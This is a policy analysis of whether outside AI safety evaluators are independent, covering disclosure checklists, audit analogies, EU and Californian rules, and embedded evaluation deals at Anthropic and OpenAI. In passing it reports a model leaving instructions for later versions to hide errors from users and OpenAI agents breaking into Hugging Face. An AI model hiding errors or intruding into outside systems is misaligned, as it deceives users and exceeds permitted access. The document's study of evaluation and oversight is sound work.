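The first case also shows that the gap is more in the checklist than in the principle behind it. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts "relevant to the evaluation", and job talks with the company under examination surely qualify. METR did disclose them, though outside the employment question. But no item on the checklist would prompt an evaluator that wanted to hide such talks or did not think of them. Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator with a sister, a father and a job offer all tied to the developer, and claims only that no specific prompt would catch any of these conflicts.

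His second objection is that Section 2.2 bars a developer from controlling the evaluator that tests its system but doesn't bar a rival from doing so, though the evaluator would have to disclose a rival's shareholding. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

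Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced the company as an assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman concedes that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake. If the stake had any influence, it would probably push Goodfire to be harsh on OpenAI. Rules that cover only leniency towards a client would miss that bias.

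AEF-1's treatment of relatives is closer to established practice than the criticism suggests. Its specific question about family covers shares held directly by a spouse, partner or dependant, so it would not cover shares an evaluator gave to his sister. American audit rules cover the same relatives for most shareholdings, but they cover more relatives for jobs. An auditor is not independent if a parent, brother or sister has a role in preparing the client's accounts.

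Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic in 2021. A donor with shares in a developer gains if the company prospers, while a donor who fears AI may prefer alarming results, and the same donor can have both motives. It is therefore hard to guess how a particular tie might influence a grantee, and readers can't try unless the tie is disclosed.

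The last gap is probably the hardest to close, because a checklist about a finished evaluation cannot record what the evaluator hoped or feared about the next one. Adan and colleagues treat this as a question of who controls the resources an evaluation needs. Their test is whether an evaluator could choose its targets without the provider's approval, publish freely, continue its work when the next model comes out, and attack a system without risking its own access.

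They applied this test to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In one exercise, Kenya's institute devised new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. Across the cases, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the resources were at most partly independent. The sample is small and the researchers relied on published documents, but their distinction also applies well beyond Africa. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, because the company that provides the model cannot take it back. They count free credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's. By that measure, METR controls its money but not its access to unreleased models.

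Bak-Coleman found ties that the AEF-1 checklist did not record, but no case in which a tie changed an evaluation's findings. His conclusion that AEF-1 disguises evaluations that developers have "clearly captured" therefore goes further than his evidence. Still, disclosure rules exist so that readers can take such ties into account without having to prove bias, and adding a few questions to the checklist would close most of the gaps he found.

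### How accountants and certifiers do it

Financial auditors in the United States work under rules that have the force of law, and some of these rules closely fit the AI cases. Under the accounting profession's code, an auditor who starts discussing a job with a client must report it and leave the audit until the talks are over. The METR evaluator who held talks with Anthropic would have had to leave the evaluation under that code, not just disclose the talks in the report. A former employee of the client may join the audit firm but cannot work on the audit of any period when they were employed there. The firm also loses its independence if a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or chief financial officer within a year.

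Another rule makes it harder for a company to quietly replace a strict auditor. A listed company that changes auditors must announce it within four business days and describe any serious disagreements it had with the departing auditor over the previous two years. The departing auditor then writes a public letter saying whether the account is accurate. An AI developer that stops inviting a critical evaluator has no comparable duty, so outsiders may never notice.

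The rules for bodies that certify management systems are less strict. The standard ISO/IEC 42006, dated to July 2025 in a timeline by the testing company Nemko, covers the certifiers of AI management systems. These certifiers check whether a company has the policies, responsibilities and risk procedures required by another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but not whether any particular model is safe. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on the general standard for such certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which identifies the client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality but permits it and concentrates on consultancy. A certifier cannot advise a company on its management system and then certify that system, and staff who gave such advice normally take no part in the client's audits for two years.

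The table compares these rules with the Forum's and the European ones. "Letter" marks terms the Forum's open letter sets for evaluators working inside AI companies.

| Issue | AI Evaluator Forum | American financial audit | ISO/IEC 17021-1, the basis of 42006 | EU code and AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent pay | Not allowed (letter) | Banned | General duty to resist financial pressure | No financial influence by the developer |
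| Other business | No significant business with AI companies (letter) | Many services banned; the client's audit committee must approve the rest | No advice on the system to be certified | Same general rule |
| Equity | Disclosure, including shares of spouses and dependants; no ownership by AI companies (letter) | Audit firm, audit team, spouses and dependants cannot hold the client's shares | Certifier must identify and manage risks from ownership | AI Office is developing scores for financial and management independence |
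| Recent employment | Question covers only current employment | Former staff cannot audit periods when they worked for the client; one-year wait before top finance jobs | Former consultants to the client normally wait two years | No fixed period |
| Editorial control | Evaluator decides how to present results | Auditor signs its own opinion; misleading or coercing it is illegal | Certifier owns the report and makes the decision | Limits on how long a developer can delay some findings |
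| Retaliation | Calls for protection from interference (letter) | Company must disclose a change of auditor and serious disagreements | No specific rule | No legal or technical retaliation, on certain conditions |

Financial audit has the strictest entries in most rows, and its regulator inspects audit firms and can fine them. But the client still pays for the audit, as it does for ISO certification. Neither set of rules would satisfy the Forum's critics on this point, and METR is stricter than both because it takes no fee. Medical journals have a different advantage over the Forum, because an editor who learns that an author hid a conflict of interest can publish a correction or retract the paper, whereas an AI evaluator usually publishes its own report.

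### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models and to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to public safety, health or society. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how companies can show they have done this. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that violate them.

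Companies that sign the code promise to have such models evaluated by qualified, independent outsiders as well as by their own staff. A company can skip the outsiders if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip them if it looked early for outside evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account. This second exception matters while qualified evaluators are scarce, because a strict definition of independence makes it easier for a developer to conclude that nobody meets it.

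This is still a firmer commitment than the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, has described. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) states that outside assessment can complement internal testing "where appropriate".

The code also partly addresses evaluators' incentive to go easy on a company to keep their access to its models. After a model's release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions and publish the criteria for choosing them. An evaluator that meets published criteria has less reason to fear losing access over a harsh report than one that depends on a company's goodwill. The company also may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for their tests or findings if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential data. It can ask them to hold back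 a finding while it fixes the problem, normally for no more than 30 business days. These protections apply to models already on the market. Before release, when a warning could still stop a launch, the company has more freedom to choose which evaluators get access.

The code says much less about what makes an evaluator independent, and the AI Office has been trying to define this. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for a system that scores outside evaluators on both qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Influence is broader than the control that AEF-1 rules out, and it could cover the developer that supplies 40% of an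 evaluator's income.

Participants mostly welcomed the proposal but raised concerns, and some suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Commission published the AI Office's response in October and noted that its views might change as the field develops.

A score suits a field in which nearly everyone has some tie to the developers. A pass-or-fail rule would either exclude METR for accepting free use of models or treat it the same as an evaluator with no ties. But combining the parts of a score can hide a serious conflict of interest. If the pass mark were an average of six out of ten, an evaluator with ten for expertise and two for independence would qualify. A separate minimum for independence would prevent that.

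### What binds companies in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and to report on each new model by the time they release it. The report must describe how much third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not require developers to use such evaluators and has no test of independence, so a company could truthfully report that it used a firm it partly owns. An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement before passing it.

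Two other Californian bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct from the public. Clients and readers would at least know who the auditors are, and collecting complaints in one place could reveal a pattern that no single client would see. Gujarat's experience suggests that a register and the threat of removal from it achieve little unless somebody also rechecks the auditors' work.

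The 2025 text of SB 813, a more ambitious bill, would have let California's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained some protection in court if its product harmed somebody. The attorney general could have withdrawn the designation if a change compromised the organisation's independence from the AI industry. A certifier would then lose all its certification business at once, which is a stronger deterrent than losing one client. But legal protection would make the certificate much more valuable to developers. If they could choose among several certifiers, each would have a reason to be a little more lenient than the others, as New York's garages seem to have been.

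The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. NPR reported that the accord was a sign that no regulation was coming for now, and that evaluators still had no uniform set of rules.

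Koivula and Tlaie point out that many AI companies had already pledged to support outside testing in commitments announced at the 2024 Seoul summit. The Accord has more political weight, because the president also signed it, and it commits each company to at least one outside assessor. But it doesn't name auditors or set standards for their tests, so each company decides what counts as independent.

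In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This is close to the European wording, and readers can hold Anthropic to it. But nothing in the Accord would let a court or regulator object if another signatory hired a consultancy that earned most of its income from the signatory, gave it two weeks and some documents, and kept the right to approve the report.

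## Can evaluators working inside AI companies stay independent?

Outside evaluators who get two weeks and a folder of documents must take much of what a company tells them on trust. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then vowed to give them "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Embedded evaluators should find out far more than visitors do. But they also depend on the company every day, get to know its staff and learn its secrets, any of which could make their reports more lenient.

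### What evaluators gain and risk by moving in

Outside testers have mostly examined models through an external interface before release. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 GovAI policy paper, Jacob Charnock and colleagues argue that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. A company might have AI agents writing its code for months before it releases the model behind them. A tester who sees only the release version cannot tell what those agents were allowed to do or whether anyone monitored them.

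Outside testers also miss what happens in training. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If further training had made this behaviour harder to notice without removing it, a test of the finished model might have missed it. An evaluator with access to intermediate versions and training records could see when the behaviour began and how the company responded.

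Embedded evaluators can also follow a company's decisions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments as one of their tasks. METR did similar work when it compared Anthropic's private and public risk reports. A company may also be willing to show more to people on its premises, because the material doesn't have to leave the building.

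Infobae reports that Anthropic compares embedding evaluators in AI companies to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them for writing a harsh report. Embedded AI evaluators work inside a company with its permission and on terms it sets.

Sharing an office also creates personal ties, and long familiarity with a client seems to make financial auditors' decisions worse. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. A permanent team should catch problems that a visiting one would miss, but its members have more time to become friends with the people they assess.

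The companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the measures under discussion in October included having company employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer would make it harder for staff to speak frankly. The bar on working at two companies would protect secrets but would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single company. An organisation such as METR, which works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, would need separate teams.

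### The evaluators' five conditions

On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation:

1. Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, and should both disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.
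2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them make public where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. The company may redact only certain kinds of sensitive information, within a time limit, and should let evaluators speak directly to its board.
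4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators also need funding that they can count on after such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. The only exceptions should protect data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

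More than 100 people signed at first, and more than 200 had signed within a month. They include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and many academics with no obvious stake in the outcome. Others run or work for evaluation organisations that would gain work and influence if companies agreed. All signed in a personal capacity, and no authority enforces the conditions.

### Anthropic and Accenture

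On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as Anthropic intends.

Accenture and Anthropic already had a commercial partnership. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Anthropic's Claude models, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. The partnership is hard to reconcile with the letter's rule against other significant business. Accenture sells services that depend on Claude, so if Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for some common business use, Accenture's consultants could lose contracts. Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI is probably an advantage, as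 Anthropic says, but Accenture gained some of it from the business that creates the conflict.

Anthropic also pays Accenture directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic justified this by the "importance and urgency" of the work and said that long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic therefore accepts that a company should not keep paying its own evaluator, but it has not said when it will stop.

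Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but they describe the purpose differently. Anthropic describes the money as building capacity for embedded evaluation, while Accenture describes it as investment in AI safety, which could cover much more. Because this is an expected investment rather than a fee, it doesn't show how much Accenture will earn from evaluating Claude. For Accenture, $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. The wider Claude business is therefore a more likely source of pressure than the evaluation work.

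According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the arrangement allows Accenture to evaluate other developers and Anthropic to bring in other evaluators. This makes each less dependent on the other, but it doesn't remove the commercial conflict of interest.

### The dispute over who controls the report

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the sources said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

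Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. If that applies to Faculty, Accenture's team does not have the editorial control that the letter requires.

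OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Reuters relied on anonymous sources, some of whom may have wanted to strengthen the evaluators' position in the talks. But neither company fully contradicted them. Anthropic disputed the description of only some of its discussions, and OpenAI's denial did not address how much it could redact. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but in AI the same fact, such as how quickly a new training method improves a model, can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger.

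On 15 October, Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic also told its staff they could generally share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

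These terms come closer to the letter than any other arrangement, but they still fall short of it. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture (the models' internal design). Of these, the letter allows Anthropic to withhold only customer data. Anthropic says architecture details carry a high risk of leaking, but some new designs could make models harder to understand or control, and METR might be unable to examine such a change directly. Even narrow exclusions can remove a lot of material, as METR's heavily redacted November assessment showed, although METR began that project before it had this level of access.

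### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had already tried two arrangements over the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI software company. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

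The investigators had access to so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators had acknowledged their reliance on AI agents as a limitation in their own report.

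The other arrangement was a pilot of embedded evaluation from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see OpenAI's internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and lent them devices that "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose the redactions. These redaction terms were worse than in some of their earlier work, and much worse than those METR later obtained from Anthropic.

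On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and on the announcements that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months | Only agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI chooses the staff it can talk to |
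| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | Not reported | One training run; the scope of a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models and researchers; no public results about internal-only models |
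| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings during training to find and correct faults | Not reported | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It will write two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information from them, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. These rules protect Apollo against open censorship, but they still let OpenAI keep a damaging fact out of the reports on security grounds.

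The limits on conversations with staff are stricter. Suppose 200 people at a company could be relevant to an assessment, and ten of them know about a serious fault. If the company picked 20 people at random for the evaluators to interview, the chance of including at least one who knew would be about 66%. A company that chooses the list itself could leave out all ten without lying. Apollo can suggest names to OpenAI. But if an employee who is not on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, so that employee cannot report a fault to Apollo in confidence.

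Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for two weeks, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or the system's records before reporting it. This rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, although readers may not learn what the engineer said.

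Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

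METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed in October. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He is still glad the work is happening, because OpenAI allowed it voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

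These agreements do not provide the employee-like access that Altman promised. OpenAI linked them instead to the White House Accord, which sets no particular level of access, so OpenAI has probably met that weaker standard.

Goodfire's role is the hardest to describe as independent. If it helps OpenAI find and correct faults during training, it will partly be assessing its own work whenever it later assesses those models, which certifiers of management systems are not allowed to do. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Since Anthropic may still hold its 2025 stake in Goodfire, Goodfire could have reasons to be hard on OpenAI as well as reasons to please it, and these may not cancel out.

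### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason.

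Balesni gave a similar account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang did not link her dismissal to evaluators as directly, but warned that colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

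According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, adds that OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff examined their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear.

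People who use disappearing messages may be leaking information, or they may just want privacy. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The three may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may also have been glad to see them go.

The dismissals can discourage other employees whichever account is true. The letter's condition on retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them, and a private interview is of little use if the employee fears being fired for it. Even an employee who follows every confidentiality rule can be unsure what the company counts as helping an evaluator and what it counts as leaking.

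All three worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with outside evaluators. OpenAI said it remained committed to that work, and less than six weeks later it signed the agreement with METR, although METR's new access was much narrower than Altman had promised.

### How independent are the non-profits?

METR satisfies the letter's rules on ownership, other business and contingent rewards much more clearly than Accenture does. It funds its own work at Anthropic, for example. But David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

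That answers the charge of direct payment but only part of Sacks's criticism. A donor can own shares in a company without working there, and personal ties need not involve money. Bak-Coleman pointed out one such tie, the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks, but the letter also expects evaluators to mitigate conflicts, which would have meant limiting what that person could influence.

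METR's free use of companies' models could also be worth a lot, although the amount isn't public. ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 worth of AI a day. If ten evaluators used that much for 250 days a year, free access would save their organisation $1.5 million annually. The letter bans rewards that depend on findings, and nothing suggests that METR's free access does. But a company could withdraw that access after a critical report without giving a reason.

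METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence against favouritism. The November assessment embarrassed the company over its August report, but it also supported Amodei's public argument that the industry should slow down, which weakens that evidence. Evaluators who share a company's worries about AI could criticise its reports harshly and still accept its general view of the danger too readily. A critic of that view, such as Sacks, has reason to want evaluators with other opinions involved, and the letter's condition on differing viewpoints would support him.

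The best evidence that dependence affects non-profits comes from the evaluators themselves. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from redacting non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their drafting, editing and redaction decisions were influenced by a wish not to deter developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

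### How the arrangements compare with the letter

The table applies four of the five conditions to each arrangement. "Not reported" means that the published accounts of the terms do not show whether the arrangement meets the condition.

| Arrangement | Independence | Transparency | Protection from retaliation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Fails: other significant business; Anthropic may also approve reports | Not reported: Anthropic was still working out the reporting terms | Fails on funding: Anthropic pays | Not reported in detail; more limited than METR's so far |
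| METR at Anthropic | Mostly meets: no fee and its own conclusions, but some personal ties | Mostly meets: no veto, and METR can dispute redactions | Partly meets: own funding, but access depends on Anthropic | Nearly meets: architecture and privileged information are off limits |
| METR at OpenAI | Mostly meets: no fee, but OpenAI agreed to only one training run | Not reported | Partly meets: own funding, but access depends on OpenAI | Fails: one training run |
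| Apollo at OpenAI | Partly meets: its own conclusions; payment not reported | Partly meets: can explain redactions, but needs confirmation of what staff say | Not reported | Fails: approved staff and agreed topics only |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not reported who pays | Fails for internal-only models | Not reported | Fails: selected models and staff |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Doubtful: helps to correct the models it assesses; payment not reported | Partly meets: will publish some findings | Not reported | Not reported: "deep access", without a definition |

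The remaining condition, using several evaluators with different expertise, applies to each company as a whole. OpenAI has four evaluators, and Anthropic has METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Both companies therefore meet the requirement for several evaluators, but these evaluators may not all be free to publish their disagreements, since SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything. The reported terms also don't give any evaluator a way to contact either company's board directly.

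Several people at Transluce, including its chief executive, signed the letter in September, and two months later Transluce accepted terms that fell well short of it. This is understandable because refusing would have left OpenAI's alignment tests with one fewer outside check. But if evaluators accept whatever access they can get, companies have little reason to offer more. Transluce's planned second assessment would include broader access to models and information on how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions.

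## Which reforms would remove the temptation to pass?

Evaluators often accept narrow terms because they hope to be asked back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. Some proposed reforms would stop developers from paying or choosing their evaluators. Others would make a false pass more likely to be discovered, or make the consequences worse when it is.

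### A common fund to pay evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading AI companies to pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest each company give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at 2025 levels would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, assessors would move to a different company after a set period, and they could report interference through a protected channel.

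With the fund, a harsh verdict would no longer put the evaluator's next fee at risk. Central payment was part of the package that worked in Gujarat. But a flat fee did not remove bias in the experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, so the fund probably would not remove all of it.

It could also fail if companies are free to stop paying. If three companies gave $50 million, $30 million and $20 million, the largest contributor could threaten to withdraw half the budget after a report it disliked. Multi-year commitments would weaken that threat, and a compulsory levy would remove it. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, provide the first money and bring the founding members together. Industry might therefore also influence early decisions about who qualifies as an assessor.

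A fund cannot make a company open its doors, a problem that METR faces even though it pays its own way.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would collect fees from companies that opt in, pay auditors, and decide which auditor examines which company. It would also accredit auditors against minimum standards and help new auditing firms start up.

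Assigning each developer a single evaluator would end evaluator shopping. In the earlier example, a developer that could try five honest evaluators and publish the best result had a 41% chance of a false pass. With one assigned evaluator, the chance falls to 10%.

The clearinghouse could match evaluators to companies by expertise, but companies would then have a reason to lobby the people who do the matching. A lottery is harder to influence, but its main drawback is a poorer fit. If six accredited evaluators can test for biological risks and two are much better than the rest, a lottery picks one of the weaker four two times out of three. Each new team would also have to learn the company's systems, and more outsiders would learn its secrets. Drawing an evaluator for a fixed term of two or three years would reduce the last two problems, although it would give the evaluator and the company's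 staff more time to become friends.

A lottery also works only if the developer has to accept the result, as the Gujarat factories had to. A company that joined the clearinghouse voluntarily could leave after a draw it didn't like.

The memo favours private auditors under federal oversight partly because it predicts that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, will erode neutral technical work inside government agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and it would have the same weakness if political appointees could influence which auditors it accredits.

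### How many re-tests are enough?

Back-checks raise the chance of exposure directly. In the earlier model, an evaluator gains $2 million from a wrongful pass and loses $20 million if somebody exposes it, so leniency pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. Suppose that a second team re-tests one evaluation in five, at random, and catches a false pass 60% of the time. The chance of exposure is then

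0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, or 12%

The expected loss is 12% of $20 million, or $2.4 million, which is just enough to outweigh the gain. Small changes undo it:

| Situation | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five re-tested, 60% caught, $20 million penalty | 12% | $2.4 million | No |
| Experts are scarce, so only one in ten is re-tested | 6% | $1.2 million | Yes |
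| Less skilled re-testers catch only 40% | 8% | $1.6 million | Yes |
| The penalty is $15 million | 12% | $1.8 million | Yes |
| The evaluator owns only $5 million | 12% | $0.6 million | Yes |

The second team would have to re-test two evaluations in three to deter the evaluator with $5 million. Real penalties can be even smaller. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* mentions a $745,000 fine for the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed. A penalty that size would not deter an evaluator that stood to gain $2 million, even if every false pass were discovered.

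Heavy penalties can also hurt honest evaluators. Suppose the re-testers wrongly find fault with 5% of sound passes. An honest evaluator then has a 1% chance of losing $20 million each time it passes a sound system, an expected cost of $200,000. That is between a third and two-thirds of the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-1 audit. Some honest evaluators would leave the field, and others would protect themselves by failing systems that deserve to pass. Somebody therefore has to investigate a disagreement before punishing anyone, and the re-tests should cover fails as well as passes.

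Fully repeating one in five audits adds 20% to the average cost, or $60,000 to $120,000 per AAL-1 audit. Re-running only the most important results would be cheaper.

The 60% detection rate is an assumption, and for some faults it is far too high. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR how hard it is to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of a test. A second team that uses similar methods will tend to miss the same dangers as the first.

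### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues would have their "auditor of auditors" run the re-tests and impose the penalties, which could include revoking an evaluator's accreditation. They also want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for studies of audit quality and publish the findings.

Their model is the American accounting board, and there is some evidence that its inspections help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, comparing those the board could inspect with those in countries that barred its inspectors. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. This evidence is only suggestive, because these are indirect measures of quality and the countries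 that refused inspections may differ in other ways.

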